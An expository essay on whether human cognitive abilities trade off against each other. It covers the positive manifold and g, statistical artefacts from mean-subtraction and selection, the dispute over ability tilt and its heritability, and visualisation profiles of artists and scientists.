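# Trade-offs among human cognitive abilities, and whether a machine could combine more of them than any person

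## What is a trade-off between abilities, and can one exist when test scores rise together?

Cognitive abilities are the capacities with which people perceive, remember, reason, calculate and use language. Psychologists estimate them with tests, such as defining words, continuing a number series or mentally rotating a drawing of a solid object. For more than a century, the central finding has been that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. Yet a familiar idea is that being gifted in one area makes a person weaker in another, and some studies do report abilities that seem to work against each other. If people cannot excel at everything because each has one brain and one lifetime to divide, an artificial system might escape the limit, but it might not if the limit applies to any system that thinks.

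Two statistical measures are used throughout this literature. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a person 2 SD above the mean has scored higher than about 98% of people. The correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together and ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If a vocabulary test and a reasoning test have a correlation of 0.4, people who are 1 SD above the mean in vocabulary are, on average, 0.4 SD above the mean in reasoning. Some people with a large vocabulary will still reason poorly.

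### The positive manifold

Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, credits the British psychologist Charles Spearman with noticing it first, in 1904. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, demonstrated it with an unusually wide range of 62 tasks. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tasks, 1,847 (98%) correlated positively, and the mean correlation over all pairs was 0.41. The 44 negative correlations were tiny, averaging about −0.07, and even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

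A weakness of the study is that each participant took only a random handful of the 62 tasks, typically six or seven. Even with seven tasks each, only about one person in ninety would take both tasks in any given pair. Each correlation is therefore based on a small fraction of the sample, and sampling error alone could account for many of the 44 exceptions. The average across all 1,891 pairs is far more reliable than any single correlation.

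In other collections of tests, the correlations are less consistently positive. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual with collective intelligence, reports that close inspection of the hundreds of correlation tables in one archive of intelligence-test data often reveals low, zero and negative values. In the battery used in *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, only a slight majority of the correlations were above zero, and fewer than half reached 0.1. The researchers expected this because they had included tasks that they thought unlikely to draw heavily on reasoning. How strong the manifold looks depends partly on which tests are included.

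Spearman explained these correlations by a single common factor. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is used to find a small number of unobserved variables that would reproduce the observed correlations. With mental tests, one such variable, called general ability or g, typically accounts for much more of the variation than the others. According to Kyllonen, g accounts for 30–70% of the variance (the square of the SD) between people in any test score. In the data of Erceg and colleagues, the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tasks that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 45% of the variance. The share dropped very sharply after that component, though they warn that the random allotment of tasks may have affected the pattern of decline.

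The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets for a 1993 book and, as Kyllonen recounts, arranged the results in three layers. The top layer is g. The second has eight broad abilities, such as visual perception, memory and processing speed. Each of these covers between 4 and 14 narrow abilities, such as mental rotation, which form the third layer. The main models of this type list about 80 narrow abilities in total. Critics think the list is too long and not well enough justified, and some doubt that a person's profile of strengths and weaknesses adds much reliable information once g is known.

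Researchers dispute what g is. According to the sampling account, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces to work from 1916 and 1927, test scores correlate only because any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. If each test measured just one thing, the correlations would disappear. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used adult intelligence test, cautions that researchers derive g by comparing people with each other, yet many treat it as something inside each person that produces their performance. Arguments about trade-offs run into problems when they make the same inference from a pattern across a population to a mechanism in one mind.

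### Three claims under one word

A trade-off between two abilities may mean a negative correlation across people, where those who score higher in one tend to score lower in the other. Raw scores on most pairs of tests don't show this kind of trade-off because they correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold.

In an allocation trade-off, improving one ability leaves a person weaker in another than they would otherwise have been, because both draw on a limited resource, such as time, attention or neural tissue. A student who studies algebra in the evenings instead of French, for example, ends up with worse French than she would have had, whatever other students score. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, describes a version that psychologists call investment theory, in which time is limited, so effort put into mathematics builds mathematical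 skill and holds back verbal skill.

A design trade-off is a limit that prevents any system of a given kind and size from maximizing two properties at once. For example, an image sensor of fixed area can have large light-collecting cells, which give a cleaner picture in the dark, or small ones, which give finer detail. A bigger sensor would ease this limit, but using the finished camera differently would not. Test scores alone cannot establish whether brains and computers face such limits, because that depends on biology and computation.

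Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Scores in two regional languages might correlate negatively across a country merely because different schools teach them, even if learning one language made no pupil worse at the other. Conversely, two abilities might correlate positively across people even though improving one weakens the other within every person. This second case is less obvious and more important here.

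### How a cost can hide behind a positive correlation

Biologists ran into this problem with animals. They have often failed to find the trade-offs that evolutionary theory predicts, such as lower survival in animals that put more into reproduction, or smaller offspring when a parent has more of them. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis in which studies of individual animals often showed little or no sign of such trade-offs, and another that found a positive genetic correlation overall between survival and other traits of the same kind.

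A classic model published by the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong in 1986 explains how two traits can rise together despite a trade-off between them. Individuals differ in how many resources they have as well as in how they divide them. For example, families with expensive houses often own expensive cars too because they have more money, even though money spent on the house can't be spent on the car.

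The model carries over to abilities with very little change. Give each person a total resource R, and let the person put a fraction B of it into ability X and the rest into ability Y:

X = B × R

Y = (1 − B) × R

Within each person, R is fixed, so every unit that X gains is a unit that Y loses. Across people, R has mean m and SD s, and B has mean b and SD t. We assume that R and B are independent, so people with large resources divide them no differently from people with small ones. The correlation between X and Y has the same sign as their covariance, which equals the mean of XY minus the product of the means of X and Y.

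The product XY is B(1 − B) × R². Because R and B are independent, the mean of this product is the mean of B(1 − B) times the mean of R². The mean of B(1 − B) is b(1 − b) − t², and the mean of R² is m² + s². The product of the means of X and Y is b(1 − b)m². Subtracting gives

covariance of X and Y = b(1 − b)s² − t²(m² + s²)

The first term grows with differences between people in how much they have and raises the correlation, while the second grows mainly with differences in how they divide it and lowers the correlation. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the SDs of X and Y. When the average split is even, X and Y have the same variance, b²s² + t²(m² + s²), so the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

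Suppose R averages 100, B averages 0.5, and the SD of B is 0.05, so that most people devote between 45% and 55% of their total to X. If the SD of R is 15, the covariance is 56.25 − 25.56 = 30.69, the variance is 81.81, and the correlation is about +0.38. If the SD of R is only 5, the covariance is 6.25 − 25.06 = −18.81, the variance is 31.31, and the correlation is about −0.60. The correlation changes sign when the SD of R is close to 10, where R and B each have an SD of about a tenth of their mean.

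In both populations, a person with 100 units who moves from an even split to 55–45 gains 5 points in X and loses 5 in Y. If the SD of R were about 15.6, X and Y would correlate at 0.41, the mean correlation that Erceg and colleagues found among their 62 tasks. So a positive correlation of the size psychologists usually see is compatible with a strict point-for-point trade-off within every person. This doesn't show that the trade-off exists, because the same correlation is just as compatible with there being none, and anyone can suppose a hidden trade-off wherever the data fail to show one.

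The assumption that R and B are independent is also doubtful. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection*, a review of work on livestock and laboratory animals, calls it too restrictive for the variety of ways in which species divide their energy. Suppose three people have totals of 80, 100 and 120 points, and put 40%, 50% and 60% of them into X and the rest into Y. They score 32, 50 and 72 in X, and 48, 50 and 48 in Y. The correlation is close to zero, even though the largest total is 50% higher than the smallest and every point put into X is one fewer for Y. Human beings may well show this pattern, if able people are more inclined to specialise or have more opportunity to. If so, neither the sign nor the size of a raw correlation is a reliable guide to the strength of the trade-off.

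### Negative correlations that subtraction creates

A researcher can remove the variation in totals that may hide a trade-off by subtracting each person's own average from that person's scores. But the remaining strengths and weaknesses will oppose each other whether or not the abilities trade off.

With two tests, someone who scores 70 in mathematics and 60 in vocabulary has a mean of 65, and subtracting it leaves +5 and −5. Everyone's two numbers are now equal and opposite, so the correlation is exactly −1. This would happen even with unrelated measures, such as shoe size and rainfall, once both were on a common scale. Any measure based on differences needs the same caution, including tilt, the gap between one person's scores on two abilities, such as mathematics minus verbal.

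For more than two tests the effect is weaker but follows a simple rule. Suppose a person takes k tests with equal spread and equal correlations among them. After the subtraction, the k remaining numbers add up to zero for every person, so their sum does not vary at all. The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus all the covariances. If each remaining score has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then

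k × v + k(k − 1) × c = 0

and the correlation, c divided by v, is −1/(k − 1). The original correlation appears nowhere in the result. Tests that correlated at +0.8 and tests that did not correlate at all end up with the same negative figure, as Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, proved. ("Ipsative" is the technical word for scores that have meaning only relative to the same person's other scores.)

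Some personality questionnaires ask people to rank statements against each other, so everyone's points add up to the same total. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) shows how this distorts the correlations between scales. With three scales of similar spread, the average correlation tends to −0.5 however the traits are really related, while with 30 scales it is only about −0.03. The distortion is therefore worst for small sets of scores, and studies that compare mathematical with verbal ability use about the smallest set possible.

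Clemans also worked an example with real data from 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953. They had taken six tests, and 14 of the 15 correlations between the tests were positive, though one of those was practically zero. After the subtraction, 11 of the 15 were negative.

| Pair of tests | Original correlation | After subtracting each student's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and spelling | 0.55 | 0.24 |
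| Mechanical knowledge and mathematics | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics and quantitative reasoning | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Vocabulary and mathematics | 0.34 | −0.44 |
| Spelling and mathematics | 0.21 | −0.48 |
| Mean of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | −0.20 |

Six tests with equal spreads and equal correlations would give −1/5, or −0.20. Clemans's tests were not equally correlated, but the mean of the altered correlations in his table is almost exactly −0.20, so that is a sensible baseline for the right-hand column. The correlation between vocabulary and mathematics is −0.44, well below the baseline, so the arithmetic of averages does not fully explain it. Clustering among the tests could explain the rest, since vocabulary goes with spelling, and mechanical knowledge goes with mathematics. Because the altered scores must balance, any correlations that stay positive within these clusters force the correlations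 between clusters further down. Students in this table with relatively good vocabulary tend to have relatively poor mathematics, but the table gives no reason to think that their vocabulary made their mathematics worse.

More sophisticated methods remove g instead of the plain average. The residual score is the part of a test score that g does not predict. Clemans showed that the older methods of removing g give nearly the same result as subtracting means. He compared his altered covariances with what remained after removing the first centroid factor, an early hand-calculated stand-in for g. In the student data, no entry differed by more than 0.05.

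Residuals from a modern latent factor model need not follow the −1/(k − 1) rule exactly. The model treats each score as a multiple of g plus a remainder, and it treats g as an unobserved quantity that does not have to equal any sum of the tests at hand. If five tests of equal quality share nothing except g, their true remainders correlate at zero, but subtracting each person's mean from the same five scores produces correlations of −0.25. A negative correlation among latent factor residuals is therefore somewhat more interesting than one among mean-removed scores.

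The protection is only partial, because nobody observes g directly. If a researcher estimates g as a weighted sum of the same tests and then removes the estimate by regression, the weighted sum of the residuals is again zero for every person. Estimating g from a separate set of tests avoids this constraint, but an imperfect estimate leaves some general ability in all the residuals, which pushes their correlations upwards. The baseline for judging a reported correlation between residuals therefore depends on how the researcher estimated g, and it is seldom safe to assume that the baseline is zero.

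### Negative correlations that admission creates

A negative correlation can also come from the choice of whom to study. Suppose that 100 applicants sit a mathematics test and a verbal test, each with a score from 1 to 3, and that the scores go together in the usual way:

| | Verbal 1 | Verbal 2 | Verbal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Mathematics 2 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Mathematics 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

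Across all 100 applicants, the correlation is +0.50. A college that admits everyone with a total of at least 4 takes 64 of them, and the correlation within that group is −0.01. A stricter college that requires at least 5 takes 36, and the correlation falls to −0.29. No applicant's score has changed. The stricter college rejects everyone who is weak or middling in both subjects, so any student it admits with a lower score in one subject needed a top score in the other to get in.

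Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox or collider bias. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* illustrates it with a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The two abilities are negatively correlated among its students even if they are uncorrelated among applicants. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* gives an example closer to mental testing. Doctors and researchers classify people as depressed by their total score over symptoms. Studying only depressed people therefore selects on that total, which weakens the correlations among the symptoms and can eventually turn them negative.

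Researchers have often assumed that selection distorts averages and percentages but leaves correlations more or less intact. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, argue against that assumption for large health studies, where both recruitment and dropout can select people. Research on abilities is at least as vulnerable to selection, because much of it draws on university students, members of professions or children in gifted programmes, who were all selected partly on some combination of the abilities being studied.

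The artefact closely resembles a real trade-off. In the resource model, a true trade-off becomes visible when the people in the sample have nearly equal totals. Selecting people on their total score tends to make totals more equal, but it produces a negative correlation whether or not a trade-off exists. Subtracting each person's average from their scores doesn't distinguish the two cases either. With two abilities, it gives a correlation of −1 both when each point gained in X means a point lost in Y and when X and Y are unrelated.

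### Adding experiments to correlations

Psychologists had recognized this problem by 1969. Physiological experiments suggested to some of them that certain neural processes behind simple perceptual-motor tasks oppose those behind perceptual restructuring, in which a person picks out a plain shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Ordinary correlations could not confirm this, because large differences in general ability between people hide the opposition within each person. Statistically removing general ability, or g, did not help, because the removal itself produces negative correlations, which a critic could fairly dismiss as artefacts. Psychologists therefore proposed combining correlation with experiment.

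An experiment avoids the problem by changing something in a person and measuring both abilities before and after. The change might be a drug, training or a second task that occupies attention. In the model, the experimenter tries to shift B without changing R. If X rises and Y falls in the treated group but not in a randomly chosen comparison group, neither subtraction nor selection can have created the result. Correlations can still show whether the abilities that move in opposite directions under treatment also have residuals that correlate more negatively than the arithmetic requires, and whether the effect is large enough to matter among existing differences between people.

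Biologists have reached a similar view about trade-offs they expected but have not found. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* examines why animals with strong immune defences do not seem to be worse off in other ways. It suggests that comparing averages between species reduces the problem of unequal resources, but holds that only experiments could reveal a trade-off unequivocally.

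Experiments on people also have limitations. A stimulant or a bad night's sleep changes R as well as B, so both scores may rise or fall together and hide the transfer between them. A few weeks of training are a poor substitute for the twenty years it takes to become a mathematician or a translator, and no one can randomly assign people to spend twenty years that way. Even a successful experiment of this kind wouldn't establish a design trade-off, because it only shifts resources within one person's existing brain. Testing for a design limit requires comparing systems of the same size but different construction, which is hard to do with human brains.

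## What do score profiles show once general ability is set aside?

Two people with the same average score on a set of mental tests can have very different profiles. One may rotate shapes easily but struggle to find words, while the other does the reverse. To look for trade-offs in such profiles, psychologists have used residual scores, which remove the part of each score that general ability (g) predicts, and tilt, the difference between two of a person's scores.

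### What remains of 42 tests

In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, 436 adults took 42 mental tests. The psychologists Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard first modelled the scores in four layers, with the tests at the bottom, then eight specialised abilities, then three broad abilities (verbal, perceptual and image rotation), and general ability, or g, at the top. They then used regression to remove the effects of g from the scores and fitted a new factor model to what remained (Johnson, Jung and colleagues, 2007, *Cognitive abilities independent of IQ correlate with regional brain structure*).

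The new model in *Sex differences in mental ability* (Johnson and Bouchard, 2007) had three independent dimensions. The first ran from image rotation to verbal ability. The second, called focus–diffusion, ran from attending to details one at a time to spreading attention over many cues at once. The third was memory for content. Most people were near the middle of the first two dimensions, but those towards either end were relatively strong in one area and relatively weak in the opposite one, whatever their level of g. Johnson and Bouchard therefore wrote that these two dimensions "appear to involve trade-offs". The memory dimension did not set one ability against another.

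Coyle reports a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.55, between the verbal residuals and the spatial and rotation residuals. However, removing g forces some negative correlation. If the eight specialised abilities had equal weight and no grouping, and their residuals had to sum to zero, the forced correlation would be −1/7, or about −0.14. But the abilities belong to three broad families, and if the members of each family rose and fell together almost perfectly, the forced correlation between families of equal weight would approach −0.50. Residuals from a latent factor model need not match either figure exactly, but −0.55 is close enough to −0.50 that it is unclear how much of it, if any, reflects competition between abilities.

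Sex differences may also contribute. *Sex differences in mental abilities* (Johnson and Bouchard, 2007) notes that men and women differ very little, if at all, in general ability, but men do better on visuospatial tasks and women on verbal usage and perceptual speed. An analysis that pooled the sexes without adjusting for this would show some opposition between residual rotation and verbal ability even if there were no trade-off between the two skills within either sex.

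Johnson and Bouchard also found that the tests did not measure quite the same thing in people at different positions on the two dimensions, which suggests that people solve the same problem in different ways. Johnson and colleagues compare specific abilities to tools and general intelligence to the skill of the person using them. Someone with high general intelligence and little talent for rotating images might work out a rotation problem by other means and score as well as a less intelligent person who simply sees the answer. On this view, a verbal profile may partly reflect which abilities a person tends to use, which is a weaker claim than saying that a good vocabulary uses up something that image rotation needs.

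### The search for the two dimensions in the brain

Johnson and colleagues next looked for physical correlates of these dimensions in brain scans of 48 healthy volunteers, 23 from New Mexico and 25 from California. They excluded three people who had extreme focus–diffusion scores and the lowest IQs, leaving 45. Giving each volunteer 42 tests was impractical, so the researchers estimated the dimensions from a standard intelligence test. For rotation–verbal, they subtracted the vocabulary score from the score on a task of copying patterns with coloured blocks, then divided the difference by IQ and multiplied by 100. Such formulas had correlated at about 0.7 with the dimensions in the original Minnesota sample, but nobody knew whether the correlations would be as strong in other samples.

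Position on the rotation–verbal dimension correlated with the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, in one temporal and one frontal region. Position on the focus–diffusion dimension correlated with grey matter volume in a visual region at the back of the brain. Both dimensions also correlated with white matter, which connects brain regions. The researchers used a significance threshold of p < 0.001 at each location but did not correct for the very large number of locations they tested, and they called the work exploratory.

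Even a firm replication would provide little evidence about trade-offs. If brain tissue were the limited resource, a person with more of it in a region useful for language should have less in a region useful for rotation than they would otherwise have had. The study didn't test this, because it related each region to a difference between two test scores. It also could not show whether a brain had favoured one skill from the start or had been changed by years of practice.

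### Tilt and investment theory

Tilt is the difference between two scores, which makes it simpler to calculate than a residual. A student with 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal on the SAT, an American college admissions test, has the same tilt as one with 500 and 300, although the first student scored much higher on both. Investment theory, which goes back to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, explains tilt as a trade-off in how people divide their time and effort. Interests, opportunities and early strengths lead one adolescent into mathematics and another into literature, and their tilts should grow as they specialise.

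Most of Coyle's evidence comes from a survey of 8,989 young Americans who took military aptitude tests, many of whom also took college admissions tests. He and his colleagues asked whether a relative strength on one set of tests predicted later choices and scores on the other set. The figures below are standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations. They are positive within a field and negative across fields, so a relative strength in mathematics goes with less verbal ability and fewer humanities degrees.

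| Relative strength | What it predicted | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Residual on one admissions subtest | Mathematical and verbal ability on the military tests | 0.29 |
| Residual on one SAT subtest (160,670 college students) | Grades in science and humanities courses | 0.17 |
| Tilt on admissions tests | Mathematical and verbal ability on the military tests | 0.28 |
| Tilt on admissions tests | College subjects and jobs | 0.35 |
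| Residual based on several military tests | Admissions scores, tilt, college subjects and jobs | 0.51 |

These relations are substantial for a field in which many psychologists had assumed that little except g predicts much. But the negative signs are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. In the analysis behind the first row, mathematical residuals had an average coefficient of +0.29 with mathematical ability and −0.32 with verbal ability. The researchers had removed a g estimated from the military tests. A score that is unrelated to a weighted sum of several abilities can't be positively related to one of them without being negatively related to at least one other. Some negative relation was therefore inevitable, but the method didn't require it to be with verbal ability, so that result is informative, as is the near absence of any relation with technical knowledge and mental speed.

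That pattern is hard to explain if the trade-offs come from limited time. An adolescent who spends weekends repairing cars has fewer hours for algebra and novels, so technical strength should go with lower scores in both mathematics and verbal ability. Coyle later found such a negative relationship in the same survey, but it was weak, at about −0.12. Car repair may mostly replace television, or the larger trade-off between mathematical and verbal ability may not be mainly due to time.

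Coyle also cites a study of 175,000 English schoolchildren who took verbal, quantitative and non-verbal reasoning tests. After g was removed, the residuals correlated positively with raw scores in the same subject and negatively with those in other subjects, in a range from −0.21 to +0.40. Suppose that three tests correlate with one another at 0.76 and that there are no trade-offs between abilities. Subtracting each child's average from their mathematics score leaves a remainder that correlates at +0.40 with the mathematics score and −0.20 with the verbal score. If the researchers estimated g from the same three tests, removing it could by itself produce nearly the whole pattern.

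### Growing apart in adolescence

If specialisation creates tilt, older adolescents should show more of it. Coyle (2025), in *Effects of Age and Processing Speed on Tilt Are Primarily Linear*, tested this in 6,969 of the survey's participants, aged 13 to 17. He measured the gap between each person's technical and academic scores, regardless of which was higher. The gap grew with age, but the correlation was only 0.11, so age accounted for about 1% of the variance in tilt. Coyle had predicted in 2018 that tilt would grow faster as the effects of investment built up, but the curved and interactive effects that would have indicated this generally explained less than 1% of the variance.

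In *Age and Sex Differences in Spatial and Mechanical Tilt in Adolescence*, Coyle (2025) examined the direction of the gap in the same sample. With age, both sexes tilted increasingly towards academic ability, while mechanical and spatial tilt fell, although the sex difference in mechanical tilt widened. Coyle had expected boys to tilt increasingly towards mechanical and spatial ability. Investment theory can explain the result after the fact, because schools teach mathematics and reading far more than mechanics.

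Neither study shows that anyone got worse at anything. A falling mechanical tilt may only mean that academic scores rose faster than mechanical ones. The participants at each age were also different people, so the results cannot show whether the adolescents who improved most in one area fell behind in another.

### The profiles of highly gifted adolescents

The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow and their colleagues were the first to study tilt systematically, in adolescents who scored in the top 1% on the SAT at around age 12. They followed the participants into adulthood and found that total scores predicted their income and level of education, while tilt predicted their field. Those with a mathematical tilt tended to take degrees in science and engineering and to obtain patents. Those with a verbal tilt tended to take humanities degrees, write books or work as journalists.

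Tilt can carry information that the total score lacks, because the total doesn't show which of the two scores was higher. Coyle and others treat tilt's predictive power as surprising because tilt was unrelated to the total in this group, but the sum and the difference of two scores with equal spread correlate at zero whatever the scores measure.

We should also expect lopsided profiles at the extremes even without any trade-off. A person at the top 1 in 10,000 level in mathematics scores about 3.7 SD above the mean. If mathematical and verbal scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6, people at that level average about 2.2 SD above the mean in verbal ability, higher than nearly 99% of the population, but only about 3% of them are equally exceptional in both. A group selected for reaching this level in either subject would therefore include many people who are stronger in mathematics,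 many who are stronger in verbal ability, and few who reach it in both. The verbal scores of the high-mathematics members would be low only compared with their own mathematics scores.

### The dispute over what a tilt correlation means

Since 2022 a group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm has argued that the evidence from tilt is an artefact. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2024), in *Spurious heritability of ability tilts*, set out the central formula. If X and Y have the same spread, the correlation between the tilt X − Y and some other measure Z is

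[r(X,Z) − r(Y,Z)] / √(2[1 − r(X,Y)])

where r(X,Z) is the correlation between X and Z, and so on. The sign depends only on whether Z correlates more strongly with X or with Y. Suppose that two mathematics tests correlate at 0.85, two verbal tests do the same, and any mathematics test correlates at 0.60 with any verbal test. A mathematics-minus-verbal tilt then correlates at 0.25/√0.8, or +0.28, with a second mathematics test and at −0.28 with a second verbal test. These are the sizes that Coyle reports for tilt and ability, although his analyses also removed g. Every raw correlation in the example is strongly positive, and nothing in it requires mathematics to have cost anyone any verbal skill.

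The formula does not make the tilt correlations false. They hold because mathematics tests share something that verbal tests lack, and investment theory may explain why. But the same correlations would appear if mathematical and verbal skill developed from separate sources, with neither growing at the other's expense. Sorjonen and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd example. Across American states, the difference between birth rate and death rate correlates positively with fertility, but nobody concludes that some states have invested in births and others in deaths.

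Coyle, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2023) answered the critics of tilt in *The heritability of ability tilts*. They pointed out that tilt in high school predicts education and occupation more than 20 years later, and that the pattern recurs in gifted and ordinary samples. They also added new evidence by comparing identical with fraternal twins in three samples, one from Georgia, Kentucky and Indiana (the Georgia Twin Study), one from Sweden, and one from the United States as a whole. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers can therefore use how much more alike identical twins are to estimate heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences. The average heritability of tilt was about 0.40. Since nearly all real human traits are somewhat heritable, Coyle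 and colleagues took this as evidence that tilts are real too. They attributed much of the remaining variation to people seeking out activities that suit them.

Sorjonen and colleagues replied with a simulation of 10,000 pairs of twins. They gave every twin two random scores, X and Y, and varied how closely identical and fraternal twins resembled each other on each, in 225 combinations. The heritability of X − Y always came out as the mean of the heritabilities of X and Y. They then returned to the Georgia data, which included body measurements, and calculated some tilts that nobody would take seriously:

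| Tilt | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|
| Height minus nose length | 0.75 |
| Head circumference minus verbal ability | 0.60 |
| Head length minus spatial ability | 0.54 |
| Spatial ability minus a random number | 0.22 |

Researchers had assigned the random number decades after the participants were born. The usual tilt correlations also appeared. Head circumference correlated with the difference between head length and verbal ability at 0.50 in one half of the sample and 0.57 in the other. By the reasoning applied to mathematics and verbal ability, this would mean that some people's genes dispose them to a large head at the expense of verbal ability.

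The simulation overstates one point because X and Y were unrelated in it, whereas real abilities correlate. The heritability of the difference between two abilities depends on why they correlate. Two abilities might each have a heritability of 0.6 and correlate at 0.5. If genes account for three-fifths of the correlation, the difference also has a heritability of 0.6. If genes account for all of it, the heritability of the difference falls to 0.2. A heritable tilt can therefore indicate that two abilities have partly separate genetic influences. But height and nose length presumably have these too, and partly separate influences don't imply that one trait grows at the other's expense, as a trade-off requires.

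### The 2025 exchange

Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and colleagues (2025), in *Tilts, developmental modules, and cognitive differentiation-integration effort*, made two main replies. They argued that a tilt makes sense only between traits in the same developmental module, a group of traits that compete for common resources. They used factor analysis to show that noses and spatial ability are in different modules. They also tried to isolate the part of a tilt that its two component abilities could not explain. In the Georgia data, almost all the variation in this part was associated with influences that twins share, such as a common home. They interpreted this as people specialising to suit a stable environment.

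In *Still spurious*, Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025) object to the restriction because time is finite. Practising the violin leaves fewer hours for long-distance running, whether or not the two skills load on the same factor. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in research on tilt generally. Whether two abilities compete depends on what each one uses up, which a factor analysis of scores doesn't measure.

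Their objection to the isolated remainder is more damaging, because a tilt is nothing more than its components. Woodley of Menie and colleagues first adjusted each tilt for g and age, which leaves

X − Y − (a × g) − (c × age)

where a and c are constants from the regression. They then removed everything that the ability scores could predict. X and Y are ability scores, and g here was a combination of them, so all three vanish. The only thing left is a multiple of the part of age that the ability scores do not predict. Twins are always the same age, so the remainder was almost identical within each pair and looked like the effect of a shared home.

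Sorjonen and colleagues checked this by replacing age with an arbitrary identification number for each pair of twins, and got much the same result. They got it again when they calculated a tilt between two sets of random numbers. The six remainders in the original analysis correlated perfectly, as they would if all six were the same leftover age. Woodley of Menie and colleagues also reported that the remainder in the Swedish sample correlated with a questionnaire on life history, roughly how far people plan and invest for the long term. The same algebra applies to that correlation, which may only mean that questionnaire answers vary with age.

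Sorjonen and colleagues accept that theories of investment or specialisation may still yield testable predictions. They dispute the statistical evidence offered for those theories, and their argument about that evidence is stronger than the opposing one.

### Tilt at work

A relative strength could still matter in practice, whatever its origin. Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, examined aptitude scores and supervisors' ratings for 23,994 workers in 80 jobs. They expected people to perform better when their tilt matched the demands of the job. The relation was in the expected direction in 27 of 36 combinations of tilt and job, but it averaged only 0.04 when the tilt matched the job, compared with the usual correlation of about 0.24 between g and job performance.

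On average, adding tilt to a prediction based on g raised the explained variance by 0.7 percentage points, and adding it to a prediction based on g and a specific ability raised it by 0.3. Kato and Scherbaum also report that tilt accounted for an average of 7.1% of total variance. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.04, whose square is 0.16%, unless the 7.1% is a share of the variance the predictors explained together.

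Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite the small gain over specific abilities as evidence that tilt matters in its own right. However, Sorjonen and colleagues show that Kato and Scherbaum had adjusted for only one of the two abilities in each tilt. If those abilities are X and Y, predicting performance from X and X − Y is mathematically the same as predicting it from X and Y, so the extra 0.3 points came from the omitted ability. Tilt would have added nothing if the model had included both. For employers, the result suggests that a worker's levels on the relevant abilities matter more than the gap between them.

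### Following the same people

A better test of investment theory would measure the same adolescents several times, scoring mathematical and verbal ability separately. Researchers could then check whether students who spend more hours on mathematics end up with lower verbal scores than similar classmates, after adjusting for both groups' starting scores. School systems that split pupils into scientific and literary tracks would suit this test, but only if scores are available from before the split. Without those, a difference at age 18 may just reflect who chose which track. If oversubscribed places were allotted by lottery, researchers could largely avoid this problem by comparing pupils who won a place with those who didn't.

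An experiment could also show which resource is scarce. A school could randomly assign some pupils to three extra hours of mathematics a week, replacing language lessons for half of them and adding to an unchanged timetable for the other half. If only the pupils who gave up language lessons fall behind in verbal ability, the limited resource is teaching time. If the others fall behind as well, the cause might be fatigue, skipped homework, or some limit on how much a brain can learn at once, and a follow-up test after a long rest would help to distinguish these. If neither group falls behind, the extra mathematics did no harm to verbal ability that the tests could detect.

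## Do people with one exceptional ability pay for it in another?

If developing one ability leaves another weaker, the effect should be easiest to find in people who have developed one ability unusually far. Researchers have looked for it in painters, physicists and London taxi drivers, among others. A weakness in these people is evidence of a trade-off only if they would have been less weak without their talent. That is hard to establish because people choose professions that suit the strengths they already have.

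### Artists, scientists and two kinds of mental picture

The most direct claim of a trade-off concerns two kinds of visual imagination. Object visualisation is the ability to picture what things look like, such as their colour and shape. Spatial visualisation is the ability to picture where things are in relation to each other and how they would look after being moved or turned. The brain processes these two kinds of information along partly separate pathways, one running from the back of the brain down into the temporal lobe and the other up into the parietal lobe. In 2010 three psychologists at George Mason University in Virginia argued that each ability develops at the other's expense, even though the partly separate pathways might suggest that the two are unrelated.

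The study tested 413 people in five age groups: 76 children aged 10–13, 123 aged 14–17, 69 students aged 18–21, 72 students aged 22 or over, and 73 professionals with an average age of 29. The children attended schools for the gifted in Moscow and New Jersey. Every age group included specialists in science, the visual arts and the humanities. The sample also included 73 children with high general intelligence but no special field, and 10 architects.

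In one spatial test, people saw drawings of a sheet of paper being folded and punched, and worked out where the holes would be once it was unfolded. In the other, they decided whether drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. To test object visualisation, the psychologists asked people to form images from descriptions and rate how vivid they were. People also tried to identify line drawings of common objects obscured by visual noise. A questionnaire about imagery contributed to both scores. The professionals took harder versions of some tests and one extra object test. The psychologists gave each person one object score and one spatial score, both relative to the mean of their age group.

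In all five groups, the visual artists were above average in object visualisation and below average in spatial visualisation, while the scientists were the opposite. The humanities specialists were average or below on both, and no group of specialists was above average on both.

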